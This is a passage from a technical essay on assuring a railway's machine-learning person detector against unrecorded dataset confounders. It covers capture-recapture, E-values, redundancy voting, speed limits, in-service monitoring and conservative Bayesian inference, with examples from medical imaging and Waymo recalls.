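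The evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about networks. Gichoya and colleagues cite a widespread but tacit belief among radiologists that race is almost impossible to see in a scan, but their article reports no test of whether radiologists can identify it. Networks' ability to predict race may also depend on the type of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound but predicted race much less accurately, and seemed to rely on known confounders to do it.

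A radiologist filling in a fault tree for an X-ray dataset in which race was linked to the diagnosis would probably have written that race leaves no trace in the images. Reviewers are better placed to identify differences in how the images came about than to judge whether those differences show in the pixels, which should be checked with a detectability test.

### Estimating what the reviewers missed

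Once the lists are in, the team can try to estimate how many confounders are on none of them. Biologists have a similar problem when they count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the marked animals turn up in the second batch, that batch probably contains about half of the whole population. This method is called capture-recapture, and its simplest formula is:

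estimated total = (number in first list × number in second list) / number in both

Suppose one reviewer lists 12 confounders, another lists 10, and six are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the reviewers have listed 16, so about four are on neither list.

The estimate depends heavily on which items count as the same. One reviewer may write "camera firmware" and the other "over-sharpened edges", and whoever merges the lists must decide whether these match. With six matches, the estimate is four unlisted confounders. Five matches would raise it to seven, and seven matches would lower it to about two.

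The formula also assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all confounders are equally easy to find. The second assumption is rarely true. Suppose there are 30 confounders. Ten are obvious, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of listing any one of them. The other 20 are obscure, with a chance of 10%. On average each reviewer lists 11, and about eight are on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 15, of which the reviewers have already listed 14, so only one seems to remain when there are 16. The estimate is too low because both reviewers found most of the obvious confounders, and the more the lists overlap, the lower the total the formula gives.

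Farrag's counts show how large this error can be. The model that had only the document did three reviews of each design. Of 141 omitted decisions, it found 79 every time, 19 sometimes and 43 never. Two of its reviews would on average find 88 decisions each, with about 82 in common. From those figures, capture-recapture would put the total at 95 and suggest that the two reviews had missed less than one decision, when they would actually have missed about 47. Repeated runs of one model are an extreme case, but two camera engineers who trained at the same company may also miss many of the same decisions.

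Reviewers with different specialities cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If the camera engineer lists 12 confounders, the labeller lists 10, and only one is on both lists, the estimate is 120. If the lists share none, the formula gives no answer. A mixed panel is therefore poor for estimating how many confounders remain, even though it is the best kind for finding them. The railway could instead ask two people from each speciality and make a separate estimate for each pair, though every pair could still miss the same obscure items.

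### How well the estimates perform

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested several versions of capture-recapture on eight requirements documents. Each document contained 15 to 29 known defects, and six to eight software professionals at NASA had inspected it separately. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size and compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects.

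The estimates were generally too low, and no version was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. The best version for three inspectors, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others, was typically 27% too low. Some versions occasionally gave estimates that were far too high, including one from three inspectors that was 15 times the true number. Briand and colleagues recommend using at least four inspectors and the version that did best with three. Using two reviewers and the simple formula is therefore the weakest way to apply the method.

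These conditions were also more favorable than those of a dataset review would be. Somebody had already found all the defects, and the researchers knew which reported defects were real. Reviewers of a dataset list possible confounders, many of which will turn out to be harmless.

The first measured software inspection, at IBM in 1976, has the same limitation. According to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, it found 82% of the defects in the product, but that percentage counts only defects that someone had found. Hazard reviews may also differ from team to team. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) note in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* that earlier work found that some methods had low reliability.

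An older alternative, which Briand and colleagues trace to 1972, is to plant known defects and count how many the testers find. Critics objected that planted defects are easier to find than natural ones, but the test is still useful when reviewers do badly. An assessor could add invented confounders, such as a different lens for the empty scenes, to a copy of the collection records. If the reviewers missed half of them, they probably missed at least half of the real ones. The team would learn little if the reviewers found them all, because the real ones could be harder to find.

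Similarly, a high capture-recapture estimate of the number of missed confounders is a good reason to continue the review, but a low estimate is a poor reason to stop.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models can lengthen the list cheaply. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. It listed 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for under $2, and the researchers merged these into 50. They write that without a systematic analysis they would not have anticipated many of the hazards, including recommendations of trails in ecologically sensitive areas. However, no group of people did the same analysis without the model, so the benefit may have come from the systematic method rather than the model.

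Many of the models' suggestions may be wrong. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies of hazard analysis in which at most about half of the models' outputs were correct. Some of this work used GPT-4, which is now far behind the best models. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also see models as a way to avoid engineers' confirmation bias, and cite research that uses models to generate defeaters for assurance cases.

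More recent evidence from another field suggests that models find things people miss. *PRISM* (2026) compared reviewers of scientific papers and found that some language models caught more critical flaws than the human reviewers did. About 3.6% to 16.2% of the flaws reported by two of the systems were invented, but no system reported an invented critical flaw.

Agreement between models is weak evidence, though. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 AI agents that unanimously endorsed a security flaw that did not exist. In another test, a model from a different family found errors in three of 19 software fixes that models from a single family had approved. Using models from different developers is therefore better than running one model many times.

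Models may also stop too early. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), models audited records that each contained two rule violations. They reported exactly one in 62–100% of cases, depending on the model and task. A team that finds one confounder this way should ask again. A report of no problems is even less useful. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model that reported no defects in a set of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23. Statisticians can often correct a count for a known rate of misses by scaling it up, but this doesn't work when the count is zero.

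A more complicated review process does not necessarily find more defects. On the document-only task, a five-stage process with assigned roles found 44.9% of Farrag's planted defects, while three separate reviews by the same model together found 54.4% in less time. The five-stage process did find nine of the 43 omissions that the single reviewer never found, so a different way of reading can catch some omissions that would otherwise be missed.

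Other systems compare the images themselves. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that examines 20 X-rays from each of two groups, describes possible differences in words, and then scores each description on all the images. They tested it on 57 pairs of groups with a known difference. The correct description ranked first in 47% of pairs (23% of the hardest ones) and appeared somewhere on the list in about 90%. When they used it to compare racial groups, it pointed to differences in how the images were taken. But Gichoya and colleagues had found that networks could still predict race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, so the system's answer needs checking, as a human reviewer's would.

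The railway could use a system like this to compare images with and without people, after covering the people so that the system doesn't report them as the first difference. The system might report summer vegetation or a lower camera position, but it would be less likely to report a slight smear along the edges of objects.

None of these studies had experts and models list the confounders in the same dataset, so they don't show how many a model would add. The railway could test this on its own data with little effort. But the dataset's specification doesn't mention the June upgrade or the labelling tool, so the model would need the same logs and messages as the human reviewers.

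## Limiting the harm of a confounder that was missed

The railway has to allow for a confounder that isn't on the reviewers' list, however long that list is. The team can estimate how much damage such a confounder could do and design the train so that a mistake by the detector does less harm.

### Planting a marker in the data

G-AUDIT has an optional calibration step, in which the auditor adds an artificial confounder to the data and measures how badly it misleads a model. The auditor gives every item a marker value equal to its label, then flips the value for a random share of items (less than half) to weaken the link. The marker takes a form that a model can always detect, such as a watermark at a fixed spot in an image, an extra word in a text or an extra column in a table. The auditor then trains a model for the real task and tests it on two test sets. In the first, the marker has the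 same link to the label as in training. In the second, the link is completely reversed, so every malignant lesion has the marker value that usually went with benign ones in training. The auditor repeats this with different shares of flipped items and plots the loss in performance against the marker's utility.

The worst-case fall of about 0.2 for the skin lesions is the difference in AUC between these two test sets when the marker had the same utility as the most suspicious real attributes. For the intensive-care records, Drenkow and colleagues found that some attributes could also lower an average model's AUC by as much as 0.2.

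Those attributes are only weakly linked to the label. In a collection with classes of equal size, a yes-or-no marker has a utility of 0.05 bits if it matches the label in 63% of items, compared with 50% by chance.

Drenkow and colleagues call the result an approximate upper bound because they held the marker's detectability at 100% and varied only its utility. A real attribute should do less harm than the marker, because it is usually harder to detect and its link to the label may weaken in deployment rather than reverse. But the marker is only a stand-in for a real attribute, which may have more than two values and may be easier or harder for a network to learn, even at equal utility. Two missed confounders could also do more harm together than the curve shows for either one.

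A railway should also replace AUC with a count of missed people, because AUC measures only how well the detector ranks images with people above empty ones, and ignores the score at which it raises an alarm. Suppose a detector reports a person whenever an image scores above zero. Without any firmware trace, images with people score about +2 and empty scenes about −2, with a standard deviation of 1. The detector has also learned to add 1 for the trace of version 2 and subtract 1 for version 1. On the original mix of images, its AUC is 0.999 and it misses 1.7% of people. When the operator moves every camera to version 1, the detector subtracts 1 from every score, so people still rank above empty track and the AUC is 0.998, but the detector now misses 16% of people. If the link were completely reversed, the detector would still miss 16% of people, and its AUC would fall only to 0.92.

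Nobody knows the utility of an unrecorded confounder, so the auditor can't look up its effect on the curve. The railway can instead decide what rate of missed people it could tolerate, then use the curve to find the weakest marker that would push the rate above that limit. If that marker has a utility of 0.05 bits and the site column already has 0.17, the team has little reason to think that every missed confounder is too weak to matter.

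### The E-value

Epidemiologists can't prove that a study has no unmeasured confounder, so they often ask a similar question: how strong would one have to be to explain the result? *Sensitivity analysis in observational research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced a single number for this strength, the E-value.

One of their examples is a study in which premenopausal women who had breastfed for 6 to 12 months had half the odds of ovarian cancer of those who had not breastfed. Because the disease is rare, this means that the women who had not breastfed had about twice the risk, a risk ratio (RR) of 2. The study did not control for socioeconomic status. To create this result by itself, a confounder would have to be linked both to breastfeeding and to cancer. The most that it could multiply the risk ratio by is:

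B = (RR_EU × RR_UD) / (RR_EU + RR_UD − 1)

RR_EU is how many times as common the confounder is in one group as in the other, and RR_UD is the factor by which it multiplies the risk of the disease. For example, VanderWeele and Ding consider a study in which formula-fed babies were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed ones. The investigators had not controlled for smoking. If smoking were twice as common among mothers who did not breastfeed, and multiplied the babies' risk by four, B would be 8/5 = 1.6. Adjusting for smoking could then lower the risk ratio to no less than 2.4, so smoking could not explain the whole difference.

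The E-value is the strength at which both links, if equal, would be just enough to explain the whole result. Setting RR_EU and RR_UD to the same value and solving B = RR gives:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the ovarian cancer study, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A confounder with both links weaker than that could not explain the whole association. If one link is weaker, the other has to be stronger. For example, a confounder that was 2.5 times as common in one group would have to multiply the risk by six. For the respiratory deaths, the E-value is about 7.3.

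More data does not necessarily raise the E-value. VanderWeele and Ding compare the ovarian cancer result with a link between breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia. Chance is a less likely explanation for the leukaemia result (its p-value is below 0.001, compared with 0.006), but its E-value is only 1.8. They recommend also calculating the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, which gives 1.8 for ovarian cancer and 1.4 for leukaemia.

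The E-value does not indicate whether a confounder of the required strength exists. Even if one does, it might not explain the result, since a rare confounder would have less effect. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) decline to set a cut-off for a large E-value in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, because what counts as large depends on the subject and on which variables the study already controlled for. They suggest comparing the E-value with the strength of the associations found for the measured variables. If there are several unmeasured confounders, even a large E-value may be weak evidence.

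### Why a high E-value would not reassure a railway

The E-value formula gives a misleading answer for the train camera. Pictures with the trace of version 2 are nine times as likely to show a person as pictures with the trace of version 1. A risk ratio of 9 gives an E-value of 17.5, which would look very reassuring in a study of breastfeeding. But the link between the trace and people exists only because of how the team filmed its scenes, and the model that relies on it misses everyone once the cameras change.

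Links that would be implausibly strong in a population are easy to create in a dataset. Few things in ordinary life multiply a risk by 17, but a filming plan can fully determine whether a picture has a person in it.

Another limitation is that the E-value concerns whether an association in the study is causal, whereas a classifier's error in service depends on which associations it learned and how they change later. The E-value would be the same whichever firmware version the operator chose. VanderWeele and Ding recommend it for studies of causes and exclude work strictly about prediction.

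### Adapting sensitivity analysis to machine learning

Several researchers have adapted this kind of analysis by treating hidden confounding as a limited change in the data. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) uses this approach to predict how individual patients would respond to a treatment. Only treated patients show what the treatment does, and they may differ from other patients in two ways. Differences in recorded features, such as age, can be estimated from the data. A hidden confounder may also cause patients with the same recorded features to have different outcomes, and the analyst has to assume a limit on that difference. The paper calls it "hopeless" to look for an efficient prediction interval without some limit on the confounder. *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (2022) also separates these two differences.

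*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) comes closer to a safety argument because it bounds a model's predictive performance. It covers data where the outcome is known for only some cases. For example, a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) similarly bounds the fairness of predictions. Both methods require someone to choose an assumed limit on the confounder. In the 2023 paper, the bounds widen as this limit rises from 1.2 to 2 and then to 5.

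For the train camera, every image has a label, and the danger is that the mix of images will change. The s-value, from *The s-value* (2021), measures how small a change in the mix would be enough to reverse a conclusion:

s = exp(−D)

D is the smallest such change, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one distribution is from another. A tiny change would be enough if s is close to 1, but only a drastic one would be enough if s is close to 0.

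The detector that relies on the firmware trace only for small or dim figures misses 1% of the people in the held-out set. If the mix of images can change in any way, the smallest change that raises the miss rate to 10% gives an s-value of 0.87, which makes the detector look fragile. Almost any detector would look fragile on this test, because the calculation can give more weight to the images that the detector gets wrong. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) warns that very small changes can usually reverse a result when every change is allowed, and recommends restricting which changes count.

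If only the shares of the two firmware versions may change, the detector would miss 10% of people only if version 1 cameras recorded all of them, up from a tenth. The operator can make that "drastic" change with a single software update, even though the s-value is now 0.10, which suggests a robust detector. The s-value measures how far the data would have to move, not how likely they are to move. Restricting the change to firmware also requires a firmware column, so this calculation can't be done for an unrecorded confounder.

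If the team can guess the values in the missing column, it may be able to reduce the harm. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, found that accuracy can fall rapidly when the influence of an unobserved confounder changes between training and testing. They assumed they could predict the confounder for each training item, but with errors that made the standard adjustments fail. They therefore estimated how strongly the confounder was linked to the label and corrected their predictions to match before adjusting. The resulting classifier was more accurate and more robust than the alternatives they tested. The railway could try this with firmware versions guessed from incomplete maintenance logs, but only if someone already suspected that firmware was a confounder.

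*Local Sensitivity Under Transport Restrictions* (2026) analyses treatment effects and finds that the worst possible confounder concentrates its distortion where few comparable people received the treatment. By analogy, an unnamed confounder could do most harm in conditions for which the detector has few images, such as people on the track at night in heavy rain, so the railway should have least confidence in the detector there.

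### Three channels and a vote

A railway can also rely less on any one model by using two-out-of-three voting. Three separate channels look for people, and the train brakes if at least two detect someone. A single faulty channel then can't, by itself, cause the system to miss a person or stop the train.

Suppose each channel misses a person with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The vote fails if exactly two channels miss the person or if all three do:

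3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

This is more than 30 times better than one channel. If a shared confounder also makes all three channels fail at once with probability 0.001, the vote fails with a probability of about 0.0013, and the confounder causes more than three quarters of the failures. If engineers made each channel ten times as reliable in other respects, the probability of failure from independent errors would drop to 0.000003, but the total would still be about 0.001. Braking whenever any one channel detected a person would not help either, because the confounder makes all of them fail.

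Three cameras with the same firmware would not protect against the firmware confounder. A camera, a radar and a lidar would be much better, since the camera's firmware leaves no trace in the other two sensors' data. But all three sensors could detect an equipment trolley that the film crew parked beside the track whenever it filmed volunteers. If all three channels trained on recordings from that campaign, they could all learn to rely on the trolley.

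Dependence between channels is a familiar problem in conventional software. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, part of the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov summarise experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several programs could improve reliability significantly, but usually much less than if the programs had failed independently. One explanation is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so separate teams make similar mistakes. Bloomfield et al. advise engineers not to assume independence, and to measure the correlation between failures where possible.

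Even a modest correlation between the channels' failures can make the vote much more likely to fail. If each channel misses 1% of people and the correlation between any two channels' failures is 0.1, the vote fails with a probability of about 0.003 under the beta-binomial, a standard model of dependent failures. That is ten times the probability for independent channels.

Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend varying the training data, model designs and software tools between channels, and using sensors from different manufacturers. For the railway, the most useful of these would be to have a different crew, with its own filming plan, collect each channel's training data. The trolley would then probably appear in only one channel's data.

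### How redundancy reduces testing at BMW

Redundancy can also greatly reduce the testing a system needs. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) proposed it as a way to reduce the enormous amount of data needed to show that automated driving is safer than human driving. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW used this approach for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

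They illustrate the saving with an invented test of a camera, a lidar and a radar, which together encounter 1,000 pedestrians. One sensor misses none of them, another misses one and the third misses two. An observed rate of zero would be too optimistic, so they estimate each sensor's failure probability as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, a two-out-of-three vote fails with this probability:

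p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

A team that tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate. Redundancy reduces the data required by a factor of about 100.

This saving depends on the channels failing independently. Suppose a shared confounder makes all three sensors fail together in one encounter in 10,000. The vote would then fail ten times as often as estimated, but a test with 1,000 pedestrians would have a 90% chance of including no such encounter. To show by testing alone that shared failures are as rare as the estimate requires, the team would need roughly the 100,000 encounters that redundancy was supposed to save. The smaller test is therefore enough only if the team has some other good reason to believe that the channels fail independently.

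Werling and colleagues assume independence in that example because the sensors work on different physical principles. In a later example, they train the three channels on independent datasets and check the shared software tools for errors. They also accept that sensors can share weaknesses, and that radar and lidar, for instance, may both fail to distinguish a stationary object from its background. They write that using different sensor principles can often minimise such common influences but not eliminate them.

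Their framework therefore includes a model of the dependencies. Experts list factors that might affect each sensor, and the team tests those factors on a track. A factor with a weak effect stays in the model if it affects several channels, because it could make them fail together. The team then simulates how often the whole system would cause an injury. This supports a safety argument much better than multiplying three small numbers. But a confounder can enter the model only if an expert lists it or a test reveals it. Werling and colleagues also note that the parameters of standard models of dependent failure are hard to estimate when failures are rare.

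Other ways to reduce road testing also have gaps. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed the methods proposed for cars and found that every one had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace road testing.

### Limiting speed

A speed limit can reduce the harm from a missed confounder even if nobody knows what the confounder is. The train detector that relies on the firmware trace for small figures would still recognise people once they were close enough to look large, so its fault would often show up as late braking.

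Suppose the train brakes at 1 metre per second squared and, after the firmware change, detects a person at 100 metres instead of much further away. Ignoring reaction time, a train travelling at 72 km/h needs 200 metres to stop, so it would hit the person at about 51 km/h. A train travelling at 50 km/h would stop just in time.

Slower trains are less useful. Werling and colleagues faced the same objection in their worked example, in which a vehicle partly blocks the car's lane. Their simulation put the risk of injury at about ten times the permitted total, mainly because of the car's speed. They rejected a lower top speed because it would have made the system available much less often. Instead, they limited how much faster the car could travel than traffic in neighbouring lanes, since vehicles tended to pull out when that traffic was congested. The railway could similarly slow its trains only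 where people are most likely to be on the track or where the training data are sparse.

The team should calculate the limit for bad conditions, because one cause can impair both the detector and the brakes. Rain, for example, makes people harder to see and rails more slippery. If the train could brake only half as hard, it would need 193 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If it detected a person 100 metres ahead, it would hit them at about 35 km/h.

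## What monitoring in service can and cannot show

Lower speeds make a late detection less dangerous, but the railway also needs to find out whether late detections are happening. Once trains are in service, it can monitor how well the detector performs with real people in situations that were not staged for filming. This can reveal a confounder after its link to the label has broken, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a link will break.

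Suppose 20 trains start service with every camera on version 2 of the firmware, and together they encounter about four people a day on or beside the track. The detector relies on the firmware trace only for small or dim figures. For two years, or about 3,000 encounters, it recognises everyone in time because version 2's trace favours the output "person". Then the manufacturer releases version 3, which processes images much as version 1 did. The operator installs it on every train in one night, and from then on the detector recognises a tenth of people too late.

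| Signal | What the railway could see after the update | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the input | Image statistics change on every train | Hours |
| Disagreement between sensors | The lidar detects people before the camera does | Days |
| Near misses | Trains brake later and stop closer to people | Days |
| Errors confirmed by later labels | Reviewers find people in images that the detector marked "clear" | Weeks or more |
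| New triggering condition | Investigators connect the late detections with version 3 | Weeks, if the logs include the firmware version |

At four encounters a day, the first late detection comes after roughly two or three days on average, and there is a 95% chance of at least one within 29 encounters, or about a week.

### Shifts in the input

An out-of-distribution detector scores each image by how much it differs from the training data. It would probably not flag version 3, because half of the training images carry much the same trace. Only the combination of that trace with a person is rare, and the detector would have to recognise the person to detect that combination.

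Confounders also weaken these monitors on images that really are unfamiliar. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained networks to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. They varied the share of birds shown against a matching background from 50% (no link) to 90%, then tested a monitor on images without birds. They set the monitor's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images.

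As the link became stronger, the monitor wrongly accepted 74% of pictures of empty land or water, up from 60%. For unrelated images, such as house numbers, the average rose from 19% to 51%. The increase for empty land or water is about as large as the variation between training runs, so the result for unrelated images is stronger evidence.

Monitors that examine a network's internal features did better on unrelated images. With a 70% link, two of them wrongly accepted fewer than 1% of those images, but they accepted 58% and 69% of the empty backgrounds. All these tests used images that belonged to neither class. A person filmed with version 3 belongs to a class the detector was trained to recognise, so the figures don't measure the railway's problem directly.

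The railway would do better to compare whole groups of images. If average edge sharpness jumped on all 20 trains in one night, a simple chart would show it by morning. But the first snow of winter would also change the chart, and the chart can't show whether the detector relies on whatever changed. *The impact of updated imaging software*, a study of breast ultrasound, found that some diagnostic models generalised well to images from updated software while others generalised poorly. A shift in the input is therefore a reason to retest the detector, but isn't enough to show a fault.

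Other monitors track named conditions. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses a fault tree to choose conditions such as fog, rain and lighting for an automated parking system, then calculates confidence in the system's object detector from live measurements. A monitor like this would help the railway slow its trains in fog, but it would not account for firmware unless the fault tree included it.

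Developers also find it hard to decide when a monitor should intervene. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners, five of whom had trouble defining metrics for monitors. One said that putting detections through a second check reduced the number of correct ones.

### Disagreements, near misses and confirmed errors

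The camera's firmware doesn't affect a lidar, so comparing the two sensors could reveal the late detections within days, unless a confounder caused the same error in both. The railway would also need to know how often the sensors normally disagree, since 0.4 extra disagreements a day would be hard to notice among 50 caused by bushes.

Near misses are more common than collisions, so they give the railway more data. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton of the engineering company Bosch suggests using them with extreme value theory, which estimates the chance of a rare extreme from less extreme cases. The railway could record how much distance each train had left when it stopped, then estimate how often that distance would reach zero. Burton notes that the assumptions behind such estimates need other evidence. During the two years on version 2, trains would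 have stopped with plenty of distance left, so the estimated risk of a collision would have been reassuringly low.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that developers should not base safety claims on extrapolated trends in disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over from an automated car.

Labels give the most direct evidence of errors, but they can take a long time to arrive. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms with 39 months of follow-up, which made it possible to count cancers that appeared between screenings. The railway can get labels sooner by having people review recordings, but if they review only the images that raised an alarm, they will never find a person the system missed. Almost all random images of apparently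 empty track would be empty, so reviewers should start with moments when another sensor reacted or a train braked late.

As with a test set filmed entirely on version 2, the only clue before the update would be more false alarms from the fleet than expected from the held-out tests. The team might respond by raising the score required for the detector to report a person, which would make the hidden fault worse.

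The scoring detector from the AUC example shows how. On version 2, with its threshold at 0, it misses 0.1% of people but raises a false alarm in 16% of empty images. Raising the threshold to 1 makes both error rates 2.3%, which looks like a sensible compromise. After the update to version 3, the detector would miss 16% of people with the threshold at 0 and 50% with it at 1.

Recalibration is still sometimes necessary. When the mammography researchers ran the Google system alongside normal care at 12 sites, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the data had shifted. But a team should find out why the scores have moved before it changes a threshold.

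### What a record without failures supports

If a detector fails with probability p in each encounter, and encounters are independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

p ≈ 3/n

For the railway's 3,000 encounters, the bound is 0.1%. The count must use encounters rather than images because a camera may take 200 pictures of one person, and if the detector handles the first correctly, it will probably handle the rest correctly too.

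The same rule gives very large numbers for cars. Burton considers how to show that an automated car travels an average of 3.85 million km between collisions, a figure based on German crash statistics. To show this at 95% confidence, the car would have to drive about three times that distance, 11.6 million km, without a collision. Burton adds that the count starts again whenever the developers change the function or its environment. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, cite a similar calculation for deaths on US roads, where showing that a car matches the average driver would take 275 million miles without a fatality.

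### Adding what the team already believed

The 3/n bound doesn't use anything the team knew before service began. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only a few beliefs from the assessor and finds the most pessimistic prediction consistent with them.

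*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) lists the kinds of belief that CBI can use. An assessor might state a limit on the average failure rate, or how confident they are that the rate is below some value, that it is zero, or that the system would pass a given number of tests. The evidence for these beliefs comes from development, including checks that small changes to an input don't change the output.

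Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system has no fault that could cause a failure. The system then runs for a year without a failure, and the railway wants to know how likely one is in the next five years. In the worst case, the other 10% is the probability of a fault that causes failures rarely enough to have a 69% chance of staying hidden for the first year, but often enough to have an 84% chance of appearing in the next five. The year without a failure reduces the probability of this fault from 10% to about 7%. The chance of a failure in the next five years is then 7% × 84%, or about 6%, so the assessor can be 94% confident that there will be none.

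Bishop and colleagues calculate how much confidence an assessor needs at the start to be 95% sure of no failures over a future period:

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Initial confidence needed that the system has no such fault |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

A clean record therefore helps most with predictions about short periods. For a period 100 times as long as the record, nearly all the confidence has to come from the initial belief.

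Bishop and colleagues accept that nobody can be very confident that a complex machine-learning system has no faults. They suggest relying instead on confidence that its failure rate is below some very small value. In the US road example, an assessor who began 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than required would need 69 million miles instead of 275 million.

For the railway, much of the initial confidence would come from the held-out test results and the claim that the training data are sufficient. An unrecorded confounder would make both look better than they should. CBI uses conservative assumptions for anything the assessor leaves unstated, but it can't correct an initial belief that is too high.

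### Kinds of event that nobody has seen

A monitoring team may also want to know how likely it is to meet something new. Suppose the railway has logged 400 unusual events and sorted them into kinds, such as a deer on the track or a plastic bag on the lens. Six kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next event will be of a new kind:

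number of kinds seen once / number of events = 6/400 = 1.5%

This is because an event removed at random from the log would be the only one of its kind in six cases out of 400. In those cases, it would be new to someone who had seen only the other events.

The result depends on how finely the team sorts events. If it splits "animal" into deer, fox and sheep, more kinds will have occurred only once and the estimate will rise. The estimate also doesn't measure how dangerous a new kind of event would be. Familiar kinds of event can be dangerous too. Construction zones would be on almost anyone's list of conditions to test, but in 2026 Waymo, which runs robotaxis, reported to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles.

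The estimate also assumes that future events come from the same source as past ones. If the 400 events took two years to collect, the railway logs about 200 a year. The update to version 3 would add about 146 late detections a year. The chance that the next event was of a kind never seen before would then be about 42%, not 1.5%.

### When every train changes at once

The 3/n bound and CBI make similar assumptions that the failure rate stays constant. Bishop and colleagues write that this is certain only if neither the vehicle nor its use changes. They expect it to hold best for small fleets with limited tasks in protected environments, and give a self-driving metro train as an example.

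The railway does not meet this condition on version 3, because the failure rate has risen from below 0.1% to 10%. The probability of getting through even one month without a late detection is now about three in a million. The railway might well think that it meets the condition, because its trains, routes and detector are all the same as before. With an initial confidence of 92%, its two years without a failure would then make it 95% confident of ten more years without one.

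A longer record would not have helped. After 20 years on version 2, the upper bound would have been 0.01%, but the update would still have raised the rate to 10%. Adding trains would not have helped either, because they would all have had the same firmware.

Waymo had a similar problem in 2025, although the cause was not a confounder. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars already had a feature that made them avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. The problem affected all 3,067 vehicles with the software. Nobody could have predicted it from the feature's earlier record, because the feature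 became unsafe only in combination with the new release.

Field monitoring found the problem. It picked up the first known event on September 22, shortly after the release reached most of the fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company installed a correction between November 5 and 17, finishing eight weeks after the first known event. No collisions resulted, but police issued 12 citations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that a school district in Austin told the regulator of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

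A change in where the vehicles drive can also make the record misleading. *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (Popov, 2025) objects to using one failure rate for all conditions and shows that the result can be too optimistic, even with CBI. In one invented example, five cars drive 500 miles without an accident, but they drive more than expected in the most dangerous conditions. The estimated share of future driving in those conditions rises from 10% to 23%, so the predicted accident rate rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 per thousand miles despite the clean record.

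Popov's method keeps a separate failure rate for each condition. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) also takes account of how often different inputs occur, and suggests updating the key estimates continuously in service. If the railway treated firmware version as a condition, it would see that it had no service record for version 3. Without a firmware column, it would add the new encounters to the old total.

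### Controlling and staging changes

The railway can avoid much of this danger by treating a firmware update as a change to the detector, even if it doesn't know that firmware is a confounder. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) includes a template for arguing that a system remains safe as it changes. For the train, the list of controlled changes should include everything between the scene and the detector's input, such as lenses, camera mountings, firmware and compression.

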